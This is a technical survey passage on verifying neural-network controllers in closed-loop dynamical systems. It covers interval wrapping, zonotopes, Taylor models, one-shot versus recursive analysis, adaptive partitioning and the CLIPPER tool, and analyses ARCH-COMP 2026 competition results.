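Some methods do better on small sets. Neumaier describes bounds whose excess falls with the square of the width once a set is narrow enough. With L = 0.9 and ε = 0.5r², where r is the set's radius, a set of radius 0.1 shrinks to 0.095 in one step, but a set of radius 0.3 grows to 0.315. Any set that starts with a radius above 0.2 keeps growing at an increasing rate. Neumaier also cites a proof by Eijgenraam that, in exact arithmetic and under natural conditions, bounds of a related kind can follow trajectories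 for any chosen length of time if the initial set is small enough. So a verifier can sometimes make a failed proof succeed by splitting the initial set into small pieces and following each one separately, but halving the set in each of n dimensions produces 2ⁿ pieces to verify.

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) measured this growth in a small example in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*. The plant has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, which both start between 0.7 and 0.9. The rate of change of x₁ is x₂ − x₁³, and that of x₂ is the network's action. They analyzed four control steps with Polar, a tool that replaces the network over the current set of states with a polynomial and a remainder, an interval large enough to cover the polynomial's error.

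From the third step to the fourth, the network's remainder grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47, and the remainder for the plant's equations grew from ±0.17 to ±0.46. In 1,000 simulated runs, the states stayed within much smaller boxes than the computed bounds. Tian and colleagues conclude that the excess comes mainly from approximating the network. But the plant's remainder also depends on the network's, which is part of the input to the plant calculation.

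A polynomial preserves how the action depends on the state, but its remainder is a plain interval that doesn't show where in the set each error occurs. Neumaier showed in 2002 that these remainders are subject to wrapping like any other box, and that a verifier using polynomials still needs a separate technique to control the wrapping.

### Training a network that gives one action per cell

Tian and colleagues avoid approximating the network. Before training, they insert an abstraction layer between the input and the first hidden layer. This layer divides the range of each state variable into equal intervals and passes on only the endpoints of the interval that contains the current value. With intervals of 0.1, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes the four numbers 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. States whose values fall in the same intervals give the rest of the network the same input, so the network produces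 the same action for all of them.

Their verifier, BBReach, repeats these operations at each step:

1. Cut the current boxes along the borders of the cells.
2. Run the network once in each piece to get its action.
3. Compute where the plant takes each piece under that constant action, using bounds on the plant's equations alone.
4. Merge neighbouring boxes, so that their number doesn't explode.

In Tian and colleagues' method, as with Bak and Tran's rounding, the network adds no approximation error, but the plant's equations and the merging still do. Tian and colleagues train the network with the rounding in place, while Bak and Tran added it after training.

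The tests of BBReach covered seven control tasks with two to six state variables and four network designs per task. In each case, the system had to reach a goal region without first entering an unsafe one. BBReach proved this in all 28 cases and Polar in 24. All four of Polar's failures were on the larger networks, which had three or four layers of 100 neurons. Verisig 2.0, another tool based on polynomials, doesn't accept ReLU networks, which left 14 cases it could handle, and it proved 11 of them. On an adaptive cruise control task, Verisig 2.0 needed 113 seconds for a small network and 2,617 for a larger one. BBReach took about 15 seconds for each on a single processor core.

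BBReach analyzed networks with the extra layer and the other tools analyzed networks without it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the verification method. Tian and colleagues otherwise gave both kinds of network the same architecture, and they report that the two kinds performed similarly on the tasks. They also started training from small weights, because large weights loosen Verisig 2.0's bounds. With larger initial weights, the sets Verisig 2.0 computed became much too wide on most of the tasks.

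The method requires training a new network, so it cannot verify one that is already in use. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten intervals per variable, two variables give 100 cells and six give a million. BBReach has to visit only the cells that the current set touches, but Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes may still explode in the worst case.

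### Growing bounds and diverging systems

Tora, one of the seven tasks, shows how far the bounds in a proof can exceed a system's actual behavior. It is a standard control problem with four state variables, in which a rotating weight has to steady a cart on a spring. On one of the networks, Verisig 2.0's bound on the action reached 10⁷ before the tool stopped. In simulation, the spread of states grew roughly in proportion to time. The failure was in the bounds, and the cart never received a push close to that size.

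Rump found similar behaviour in a calculation with no dynamics. He solved random systems of linear equations by Gaussian elimination, replacing every number with an interval. The uncertainty in the last number he tracked was about 10⁻¹³ for ten equations and 0.03 for fifty, and the calculation broke down at sixty. The bounds failed because of the number of operations, not because the exact solutions were unusually sensitive to small changes in the data.

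Sometimes a system diverges, but the bounds grow much faster than its actual states do. Neumaier analyzes a plant near an unstable resting point, where the true distance from that point roughly doubles at each step in the long run. A box around the same states grows tenfold per step. After ten steps the box is 10¹⁰ times its original width, while the true distance has grown by a factor of at most about 17,000.

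The cart gives an example in which the size of ε decides the outcome. Suppose it starts exactly at 2.4, just inside the range from which the controller succeeds. The cart returns to the mark, but slowly, and needs 15 steps to come within a distance of 1. Now let a verifier keep the link between state and action but add an error of ε to its upper bound at every step. As long as this upper bound u is above 1, it follows

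u(t+1) = 1.2u(t) − 0.5 + ε.

With ε = 0.01, the bound stays constant if it starts at 2.45, falls if it starts lower and rises if it starts higher. It starts at 2.4, so it falls and eventually settles at about 0.033. With ε = 0.03, the dividing point drops to 2.35. The bound still starts at 2.4, which is now above the dividing point, so it grows by more at each step. It passes the ledge at 10 on step 28, even though the real cart is within 0.01 of the mark by then.

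A cart that starts at 2.6 actually passes the ledge, on step 24. The verifier's upper bounds look much the same for this cart as for the one that starts at 2.4, so we can't tell from their growth alone which cart is in danger. Simulating the cart from 2.6 produces a counterexample, but no simulation from 2.4 will produce one, and the verifier needs a smaller ε to complete that proof.

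## Methods that keep track of how steps depend on each other

Boxes give each variable its own range, so they cannot represent that the push is always minus half the cart's position, or that one coordinate of a rotated square is small whenever the other is large. The four main remedies are to describe sets in a richer form, analyze many steps as one computation, cut large sets into pieces, or run branch and bound over the whole closed loop. All four take more computing time than boxes, and the growth in that time limits the systems and horizons they can handle.

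### Zonotopes and Taylor models

A zonotope describes every state in a set as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

x = c + ξ₁g₁ + ξ₂g₂ + … + ξₘgₘ.

The vectors gᵢ are the generators, and each symbol ξᵢ can take any value from −1 to 1. A box is a zonotope whose generators are parallel to the axes. Multiplying the state by a matrix A changes c to Ac and each gᵢ to Agᵢ, with no error. The square that turns by 45 degrees at every step therefore stays a rotated square of the right size, whereas its box became 32 times too wide in ten steps.

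Symbols also preserve the link between state and action. If the cart is within 0.1 of the mark, its position is 0.1ξ, where ξ is between −1 and 1, and the push is −0.05ξ. The next position is exactly 0.12ξ − 0.05ξ = 0.07ξ.

The kink in a ReLU introduces some error. Suppose the cart is between 0.8 and 1.2, so x = 1 + 0.2ξ. The neuron ReLU(x − 1) is unstable because its input, 0.2ξ, can be negative or positive. Its output is between 0.1ξ and 0.1ξ + 0.1, which a zonotope represents as 0.1ξ + 0.05 + 0.05η, where η is a new symbol for the unknown error. The next position is then 0.725 + 0.19ξ + 0.025η, which lies between 0.51 and 0.94. The true range is 0.56 to 0.94, and separate bounds on the state and the action would give 0.46 to 1.04.

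Every unstable neuron adds a symbol, and with it a generator, so 20 unstable neurons per step would add 1,000 generators in 50 steps. Tools keep the number down by merging short generators into a small box, which brings back a little of the wrapping effect. The method in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) uses one set of symbols for both plant and controller throughout the loop, and keeps the amount of computation fixed by limiting the number of symbols.

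A zonotope cannot represent curved relationships exactly. If x = ξ, then x² lies between 0 and 1, and a zonotope has to replace it with 0.5 + 0.5η, where η is a new symbol with no connection to x. A polynomial zonotope allows powers and products of symbols, so it keeps ξ² and can describe curved sets. Taylor models do much the same for functions. Each consists of a polynomial p over a box of inputs and an interval J, and it encloses a function f if f(x) lies in p(x) + J for every x in the box.

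Rump's example of eˣ − x shows the benefit of keeping track of dependence. For x between 0 and 1, eˣ equals 1 + x + x²/2 plus a remainder between 0 and 0.22. Subtracting x cancels the linear term and leaves 1 + x²/2 plus the remainder, which gives the true range of 1 to 1.72.

Some tools use Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so they convert between the two in every control cycle. Turning a Taylor model into a zonotope replaces its nonlinear terms with new symbols, and returning only a set of possible actions loses track of how each action depends on the state. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2022), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, report that the accumulated error quickly makes the result useless. Their algorithm changes only the conversion, so it can benefit from improvements to the tools for either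 the plant or the network. It was the first to analyze every problem in an annual competition for closed-loop verifiers.

### Replacing the controller with a polynomial

A tool that receives only the range of a network's outputs cannot track how those outputs depend on the state, however precise its own sets are. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) showed this in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* on Tora, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight. Their controller had 300 neurons, and the initial box was only 0.01 wide in each variable. The sets became too large to continue after two control steps when they passed output ranges to the plant tool, but the analysis continued past 20 steps when they passed a function of the state instead.

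They construct that function anew at each control step:

1. Run the network on sample states from the current set, and fit a polynomial p to the results.
2. Approximate p by linear pieces, with a proven limit on the difference.
3. Compute the largest and smallest gaps between the network and the linear pieces with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. One such variable per neuron is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off.
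4. Add the errors from steps 2 and 3 to get an interval J, so that the network's output lies in p(x) + J for every state in the set.
5. Pass this Taylor model to Flow*, a reachability tool that computes the plant's next states.

The sampling in step 1 doesn't make the method unsound, because a poor fit only leads to a wider interval.

On a Tora box 0.1 wide in each variable, the fitted polynomial was

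0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄,

plus tiny quadratic terms, and its error was at most 0.018. The linear terms vary by about 0.43 over this box. An output range would treat all of that variation as independent of the state, but the polynomial leaves an interval only 0.036 wide, about a twelfth of the size.

Dutta and colleagues tested the method on ten benchmarks with two to four state variables and horizons of 20 to 100 control steps. Passing output ranges from step to step failed on all ten. Using polynomials took between 6.5 and 57 seconds on each of nine benchmarks. The tenth, a model of a car with a 500-neuron controller, took 18 minutes, nearly all of it spent on the plant's equations.

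Large initial sets remain a problem, because they need polynomials of high degree or leave large errors. For a quadrotor model with 17 state variables, the initial box was at most 0.01 wide in any direction. The error can also grow very large if trajectories spread apart before they converge. Dutta and colleagues suggest splitting the states in such cases, but note that this can take a lot of computation for a large model.

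### Analyzing many steps at once

Any method that bounds a network's outputs over a set of inputs can be used to analyze t steps in two ways. A recursive analysis applies the method to one step at a time and uses each result as the next input set. A one-shot analysis unrolls the t steps into a single function and applies the method to that, with the initial set and all t disturbances as inputs, so it doesn't need to describe the intermediate sets.

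In the turning square example, eight turns of 45 degrees multiply to the identity matrix, so a one-shot analysis returns the original square, while the recursive analysis with boxes returns a square 16 times as wide.

Unrolling does not always give tighter bounds than analysing one step at a time, even though it uses an exact description of how the steps fit together. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) showed this in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, using a small ReLU network that imitates an oscillator with two state variables. With forward linear bound propagation, which carries linear bounds from the input towards the output, the one-shot (unrolled) bounds were looser than the recursive (step-by-step) ones. With backward propagation, which starts at the output and substitutes one layer at a time, the one-shot bounds were tighter.

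Chen and colleagues then proved that one-shot bounds are never looser for a class of methods they call separable. These methods bound an output by minimizing it over all neuron values that satisfy certain constraints. The constraints for one ReLU might be the lines that enclose its graph. A method is separable if the constraints on different layers share no auxiliary variables.

The proof compares the minimizations behind the recursive and one-shot versions. The recursive version requires only that the state at each boundary between steps lie in the computed box (or other simple shape), even if no single trajectory leads to that state, while the one-shot version requires one consistent set of values from the first step to the last. Any values that satisfy the one-shot constraints also satisfy the recursive ones, so the recursive minimum, which serves as the lower bound, is never higher than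 the one-shot minimum. Upper bounds work the same way. The result covers complete verifiers for ReLU networks, linear programming and backward bound propagation. Chen and colleagues could not identify a suitable minimization for forward propagation.

The theorem doesn't give the amount by which the bounds tighten. In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons modeled a pole balancing on a moving cart, together with the cart's controller. With linear programming, the recursive bounds became far too wide within eight steps, while the one-shot bounds stayed informative for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds of motion. The first eight steps took 161.3 seconds of solver time in one shot and 3.1 seconds recursively. In a second experiment, which included disturbances and used the weaker bounds of backward propagation, both analyses became too loose after three steps. Unrolling removes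 the error from enclosing intermediate sets, but the error from relaxing each neuron still accumulates.

Treating the neurons exactly removes that error too, but can take an enormous amount of computation. A controller with 20 undecided ReLUs per step gives 1,000 binary choices over 50 steps, which have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹. Verifying the 50 steps separately involves 50 problems with 2²⁰ combinations each, or about 52 million in total. Solvers can usually rule out most combinations without examining them.

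OvertPoly, an earlier tool by Akinwande, Kochenderfer, Barrett and Chelsea Sidrane, encodes the network exactly in this way but bounds the plant from above and below. It lays a grid over the inputs of each nonlinear term in the plant's equations, stores a lower and an upper value at every grid point, and connects neighbouring points with flat pieces. Choosing a piece is another binary decision, and the whole horizon becomes one mixed-integer program. Akinwande and colleagues report that OvertPoly took 12 seconds to verify an adaptive cruise control system over 50 steps, but 66 minutes for the car model with the 500-neuron controller. OVERTVerify, a similar but older tool, took four and a half hours on the car. Both tools accept only controllers with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, and a 12-variable airplane model was too large for either.

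Working backwards from the goal can reduce the number of steps a forward analysis has to cover. The FABRIC method, from the same research group, computes two kinds of backward sets. A may-backward set contains the states from which the system could reach a target, and a must-backward set contains those from which it is certain to reach it. If the target is the region within 1 of the mark, the toy cart is certain to be there after one step if it starts within 1.25 of the mark, and after two steps if it starts within about 1.46. A forward analysis can stop as soon as its computed set fits inside a must-backward set.

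The approximations have to err in opposite directions. A may-backward set for unsafe states must include every dangerous state, while a must-backward set for the goal must exclude any state that could miss the goal. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports a substantial reduction in the work needed to prove combined reach and avoid properties, but acknowledges that the methods for computing inner approximations remain sensitive to the number of dimensions.

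### Cutting sets into pieces

Splitting a box into smaller ones is simpler. Each piece still leaves out dependencies, but the bounds are tighter because the pieces are small. However, halving a box along each of n state variables produces 2ⁿ pieces. Twelve variables give 4,096 pieces, and halving those again gives almost 17 million. Longer horizons require even more pieces. If a closed loop stretches sets by 10% per step in every direction, a piece must start about 117 times narrower than the original box to be as wide after 50 steps as that box was at the start. With four state variables, this requires about 190 million pieces.

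*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) presents an algorithm that reduces computation by splitting sets only where and when they grow too much. At each control step, the algorithm follows a box for a fraction of the step and estimates how wide it will be at the end. If the estimate exceeds a user-chosen limit, the algorithm returns to the start of the step, halves the box in every dimension, and repeats the check on each piece, up to a maximum depth.

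Bounding the network is usually the most expensive part, so the algorithm can do this for a large piece and reuse the resulting linear bounds for the smaller pieces inside it. This involves a compromise, which an error bound by Harapanahalli and colleagues makes explicit:

error at time t ≤ eᶜᵗ·r + ((eᶜᵗ − 1)/c)·(a·ν + b·ω).

Here r is the initial error from the width of the box, ν is the error in the network's bounds, and ω is the error from the range of the disturbance. The factors a and b measure how strongly the action and the disturbance affect the computed bounds, and c is the rate at which the bounds spread. Smaller boxes always reduce r, but they reduce ν only if the algorithm recomputes the network's bounds. They don't reduce ω, because splitting the set of states doesn't narrow the range of the disturbance.

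Harapanahalli and colleagues analyzed 1.25 seconds of driving, or five control steps, on a vehicle model with four state variables and a controller with two layers of 100 neurons. Adaptive cutting with reused network bounds took 1.6 seconds and gave a final box with a volume of 1.69. Bounding the network again on the smallest pieces reduced the volume to 0.79 but took 3.3 seconds. Cutting the initial set uniformly, with the same maximum depth and bounds at the same level, took 4.3 seconds and gave a volume of 0.80. On this short horizon, the adaptive method took about a fifth less time than uniform cutting, with almost the same accuracy. They report a larger gain on a linear benchmark with two state variables, where their sets were 33% more accurate than those of earlier splitting methods and took a quarter of the time.

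### Branch and bound over the whole loop

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al.) introduces CLIPPER, a tool that combines unrolling with splitting. CLIPPER adopts OvertPoly's enclosures of the plant but replaces each one with a single linear lower bound and a single linear upper bound. The slopes of these bounds are adjustable, like the slope α in the lower bound on a ReLU. CLIPPER can then propagate linear bounds through both the plant and the controller, running many subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor, and the controller no longer needs to use ReLUs.

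CLIPPER starts with a single subproblem that covers every starting state and every disturbance. It keeps splitting it until the bounds prove the property for every part or a simulated run violates the property. Each split either fixes whether a neuron is on or off, or divides the range of a state variable at any step of the horizon. To choose a split, CLIPPER uses the bound's gradient to estimate how much each option would improve the bound.

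Splitting the state at an intermediate step has no equivalent for a single network. In the toy cart's closed loop, a split at x = 1 at step 10 would separate the states where the push has reached its limit from those where it is still proportional to the distance. Both neurons are stable in each part if x is above −1. A verifier that split the initial set instead would need to find the starting positions that lead to x = 1 ten steps later to get the same separation. After a split at an intermediate step, CLIPPER recomputes the bounds on the later steps for each part, and the proof succeeds only if every part passes.

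CLIPPER has two ways of carrying sets of states forward. By default, it uses concrete mode, which computes a box at every step and uses only that box to compute the next one. This is fast but loses the relationships between variables and between steps. Symbolic mode preserves those relationships by expressing the bounds on later states as linear functions of the starting state and all the disturbances. CLIPPER uses it at steps where the concrete boxes are too wide to prove the property. Symbolic mode still needs a concrete pass first, because the linear bounds on each neuron and each plant term are valid only over a known range, which the boxes supply.

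Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on twelve instances from the 2025 edition of the ARCH-COMP comparison. The original plants move continuously, but the tests used discrete-time versions, updated once per step by the Euler rule, x(t+1) = x(t) + δ·(rate of change at step t), where δ is the step length. A proof for such a version does not cover the motion between steps, and results on the continuous originals can differ.

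Akinwande and colleagues count ten of the twelve instances as solved, but in four of those ten the specification is false, so the tools only had to compute reachable sets. CLIPPER certified six of the eight specifications that Akinwande and colleagues treat as true. The table gives the time in seconds for each proof, with results for OvertPoly and CORA, a tool based on zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes.

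| System | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 12.0 |
| Tora | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 562 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | No proof | Unsupported |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | Unsupported |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | Unsupported |
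| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof | Unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof | Unsupported |

The improvement over OvertPoly is large, but CORA certified five of the same eight specifications, one fewer than CLIPPER. It was also faster on the car and on both navigation tasks. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping is the likely reason, because the set of states rotates as a vehicle turns, while CLIPPER reports sets as boxes and has to compensate with more splits. CORA's richer sets take more computation as the number of state variables grows, which may explain why it failed on attitude control. No tool in the comparison solved the quadrotor or docking instances, although docking has only four state variables.

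The Tora result needs correction because CLIPPER, CORA and OvertPoly all certified a specification that is false for the system as described. The Euler step is one second long, and the cart's position must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 steps. If the cart starts at position 0.65 with velocity −0.65, which is within the initial set, the Euler rule moves it to 0, then to about −1.3, and then to about −2.7. The controller cannot prevent this, because the rotating weight changes the velocity by at most 0.1 per step. The tools may have analyzed a shorter time step than the paper gives. With a step of 0.1 seconds, for example, the cart would stay within its limits, but the 20 steps would cover only two seconds.

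A separate test compared allowing splits at any step with splitting only the initial set, using 96 pieces in each case. Allowing splits at any step made the final sets 1.4 times smaller for the car and 1.7 times smaller for attitude control, but took 25% and 15% longer, respectively.

In the twelve main instances, CLIPPER never split on a neuron. The car's controller has 500 neurons, but only seven were unstable in the first concrete pass, far fewer than the 20 per step in the earlier calculation. Most of the error came from the plant's equations. Tian and colleagues found the opposite in their small example, where approximating the network caused most of the error. Set size may explain some of the difference. Their initial box was 0.2 wide in each variable, while the car's was at most 0.05 wide, and narrower sets leave fewer neurons unstable. Larger networks could also contribute more of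 the error, especially those that process camera images, for which an earlier unrolling method could handle only three steps at a time.

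## What closed-loop verifiers proved in the 2026 competition

In most of the comparisons so far, researchers tested their own new method against other people's tools. But in the annual ARCH-COMP competition, each tool's developers prepare their own entry. The competition's category for neural network controllers ran for the eighth time in 2026, and Sasaki and colleagues published the results in July.

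Four tools took part. CORA represents sets as polynomial zonotopes. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with linear bound propagation, and splits the initial set when the bounds are too loose. The fourth, immrax, solves a different problem because it models the network as acting continuously instead of once per control period, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others'.

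All four tools ran on the same server, which has a 64-core processor and 995 gigabytes of memory. Sasaki and colleagues do not rank the tools, and note that the choice of benchmarks may favour some of them. Running times also depend on the programming language. CROWN-Reach may have been at a disadvantage because it can use graphics processors and the published server specification lists none.

The 12 benchmarks are small. No controller has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The spacecraft docking controller, with two layers of 256 neurons, has about 67,000 parameters, compared with 138 million for the VGGNet-16 image classifier in VNN-COMP. Horizons range from 0.4 to 40 seconds. CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, takes 500 control steps, and no other benchmark takes more than 50. In every benchmark except VerticalCAS, a proof also has to cover the motion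 between control steps.

### Which problems the tools settled

The benchmarks contain 23 instances, eight of them variants of VerticalCAS. CROWN-Reach settled 21, proving 14 and finding counterexamples for 7. CORA settled 20 and JuliaReach 15. Whenever two of these three tools settled the same instance, they agreed. None of the three settled Docking or CartPole.

The next table shows seven of the 15 instances outside VerticalCAS, including the two that remained open. "Pieces" are the smaller boxes into which the developers divided the initial set.

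| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s, 21 pieces |
| Tora, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s, 12 pieces | 66 s, 240 pieces |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | Inconclusive | 67 s, 225 pieces | 825 s, 72 pieces |
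| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | Only for a much smaller initial set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Inconclusive | No result reported | Only for half the velocity range |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | Only for a smaller initial set, 227 s | Inconclusive | No result reported |

The quadrotor has to climb from near altitude 0 into a band between 0.94 and 1.06. At the start, its three position coordinates and three velocities can each be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and its angles and rotation rates are zero. CORA took about a hundredth of the time CROWN-Reach did to prove that the quadrotor reaches the band from every such starting state. CROWN-Reach's developers had to split the initial set into 1,024 pieces and analyze them in parallel.

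JuliaReach's bounds were too loose to verify the full set. They were tight enough when each of the six ranges was only 0.008 wide, a hundredth of the original width, and that proof took about 10 seconds. Covering the full set would take 100⁶, or 10¹², boxes of that size. Analyzing them one after another at 10 seconds each would take about 300,000 years. Somewhat larger boxes might also have worked, but splitting alone would still take too long.

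The double pendulum starts with both links tilted and all four state variables between 1.0 and 1.3. The variables must stay between −1.7 and 2 for one second. After splitting the set of initial states, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that they do, while CORA returned an inconclusive result after 5.6 seconds.

That result may reflect how much effort CORA's developers put into this benchmark. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez et al., 2024) lists a navigation controller on which CORA also stopped without a proof, after 8 seconds. A year later, CORA proved the same instance in 423 seconds by splitting the initial set recursively. The same technique might work on the double pendulum, with a similar increase in running time.

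Apart from VerticalCAS, two instances were false. One is an airplane model with 12 state variables, whose controller sets six forces and torques, more inputs than any other plant in the suite has. If every variable starts at its highest allowed value, the airplane drifts too far sideways within seven control periods. Falsifying the instance took 2 to 7 seconds, because a tool needs only one failing run and doesn't have to follow a large set of states. The quick result is therefore no evidence that the tools could prove a true property of this system.

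The other false instance is the double pendulum with a controller labelled "more robust". The label is misleading because that controller must meet tighter limits than the "less robust" one.

Simulations involve rounding errors, so a simulated failure does not strictly prove that the system is unsafe. CORA and JuliaReach therefore compute guaranteed bounds around the failing run.

### Why CartPole is hard

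The CartPole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. During the last two seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and rotation rate must all stay within 0.001 of zero. CORA proved this after its developers shrank the initial set to 40% of its original width in each of the four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps loosen the bounds. This fits the way errors accumulate. If the computed set grows by 1% too much at every step, it is 1.6 times too wide after 50 steps and 145 times too wide after 500.

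Many steps alone do not make verification fail, however. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) report on the competition's category for linear systems, which includes a model of a vibrating beam with 2,000 state variables and a load that can vary arbitrarily within limits. JuliaReach analyzed a discrete-time version over about 10,000 steps in 6.5 seconds. The model has no neural network, and its linear dynamics add little or no error per step.

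CORA's partial proof on CartPole also covers all 500 steps. The successes and failures differed in the size of the initial set. This suggests a threshold like the one in the earlier example, where small sets shrank and larger ones grew. If so, frequent steps would make the problem worse, because the verifier can add error at each one.

The strict target is another possible cause. The position and angle start anywhere within 0.1 of zero, so the computed set has to shrink a hundredfold in both. No entrant reports a run with a different control period or a looser target, so these explanations are untested.

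Covering the full initial set would take 81 boxes of the reduced width, three along each of the four dimensions. At 227 seconds per box, verifying them all would take about five hours. CORA might fail on some of them, because its proof covers only the central box, where the pole starts closest to upright, and the outer boxes could be harder.

The specification is probably true. In 2024, GoTube, which gives statistical assurance instead of proof, supported it for the full initial set at 90% confidence.

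### Why docking is hard

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another and must obey a speed limit that falls as they get closer:

√(vₓ² + vᵧ²) ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054·√(sₓ² + sᵧ²).

Here sₓ and sᵧ are the spacecraft's position in metres relative to the other spacecraft, and vₓ and vᵧ are its velocity in metres per second. Each position coordinate starts between 70 and 106, and each velocity component between −0.28 and 0.28. Simulations suggest that the controller obeys the limit for the required 40 seconds, but none of the tools proved it.

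Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, which is the only nonlinear one in the category. This is plausible because the plant's equations are linear and have only four state variables, but two facts suggest that the specification is not the main cause.

CORA's developers report that its reachable set grows explosively over the 40 seconds. The tool computes that set from the plant and the network, so the growth would occur whatever specification it had to check. The initial set is also very wide, spanning 36 metres in each position coordinate, which loosens the bounds on the network from the first step.

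Verifiers already have a way to handle a curved speed limit. The linear category includes a different spacecraft benchmark with a constant speed limit. Its allowed velocities form a disc, which both tools in that category replaced with an octagon inside it. Every velocity inside the octagon is allowed, and checking the octagon requires only eight linear inequalities.

The docking speed limit also depends on the distance √(sₓ² + sᵧ²), which is never less than (sₓ + sᵧ)/√2. Substituting this lower bound makes the limit slightly stricter and linear in the position. If the octagon has corners along the diagonals, the entire initial set satisfies the resulting eight inequalities. They might be too strict later in the flight, in which case a polygon with more sides would tighten the limit less.

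The narrow margin at the start may be a bigger obstacle than the curved limit. A spacecraft at (70, 70) with both velocity components at 0.28 has a speed of 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403. The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kilograms, so a force of less than a tenth of a newton in the direction of travel, sustained for one second, would take it over the limit. If the bounds on the network allow even that small a push, the proof fails in the first second.

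JuliaReach's partial result is consistent with this explanation. Its developers halved the range of both velocity components, which lowered the highest starting speed to 0.198, below the limit at any distance. The tool then completed the proof in about 7 seconds. But halving the range also made the set smaller and the bounds tighter, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the margin from that of the set's size.

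### What changed since 2025

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same benchmarks and hardware as the 2026 competition, so the results can be compared directly. Each of the four returning tools reported the same verdicts in both years.

JuliaReach became faster on several benchmarks. Its time fell from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum and from 232 to 66 seconds on Tora with the ReLU controller. Its developers had rewritten their Taylor model libraries after compiler changes slowed the old code, so some of the gain may be recovered speed. On a few other benchmarks, including attitude control, JuliaReach took slightly longer than before. Times for the other three tools changed little.

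Greater speed helps only modestly when the remaining problems need tighter bounds. A tool that runs three times as fast can analyze three times as many pieces in the same time, but with four state variables, each piece is only about a quarter narrower in every dimension.

Better set representations can save much more work. NNV, which competed in 2025 but not in 2026, needed 1,400 pieces and 99 seconds to verify a single pendulum with two state variables. JuliaReach now verifies the same pendulum with 12 pieces in about 4 seconds, and CROWN-Reach takes less than a second. On another Tora controller, NNV used 768 pieces, while JuliaReach needed no splitting and finished in 0.1 seconds.

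CORA last made large gains between 2024 and 2025, when it proved the additional navigation instance and cut its time on the quadrotor from 215 to 30 seconds.

### Tuned settings and familiar benchmarks

The competition shows how the tools perform when their developers run them. CORA's team adjusted its parameters for every benchmark. JuliaReach's team chose error tolerances ranging from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking, and often picked the grid of pieces by hand.

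Holzinger and Ladner (2026) point out in *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* that outside users lack this expertise and usually run a tool with its default settings. The automated system they describe stores each submission with the software it needs, so anyone can repeat the published results. Repeating them doesn't show how much work a new problem would take.

The linear category offers some evidence of how much results depend on developers tuning their tools to each benchmark. Its organizers randomly generated six systems that the developers could not see in advance. CORA's automated algorithms solved all six, the largest with 5,000 state variables. JuliaReach solved none with more than 100, although it had handled the 2,000-variable beam benchmark with step sizes its developers chose for it. Part of the difference could come from the problems themselves, since the generator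 is designed to place unsafe states close to the reachable set. The category for neural network controllers has no secret benchmarks, so nobody has measured the effect of tuning there.

Akinwande and colleagues report no proof from CORA in their tests on discrete-time versions of the quadrotor and attitude control benchmarks. In the competition, CORA proved the continuous versions in 33 and 5 seconds, respectively. The difference could come from how the benchmarks model time, from the settings, or from both.

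The competition also lacks a standard file format for specifications. The organizers still describe each problem in plain text, so tools can solve slightly different problems under the same name. In 2024, for example, CROWN-Reach's result for one Tora controller scaled the network's output differently from the written description. In the unicycle benchmark, a small disturbance acts on the car's speed. JuliaReach's developers treat it as an unknown constant, so their proof does not cover a disturbance that changes during the run.

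None of these proofs automatically extends beyond its time horizon. The quadrotor's proof covers five seconds and cannot be reapplied from the end of that period, because the quadrotor finishes near altitude 1 and the proof assumes a starting altitude of at most 0.4.

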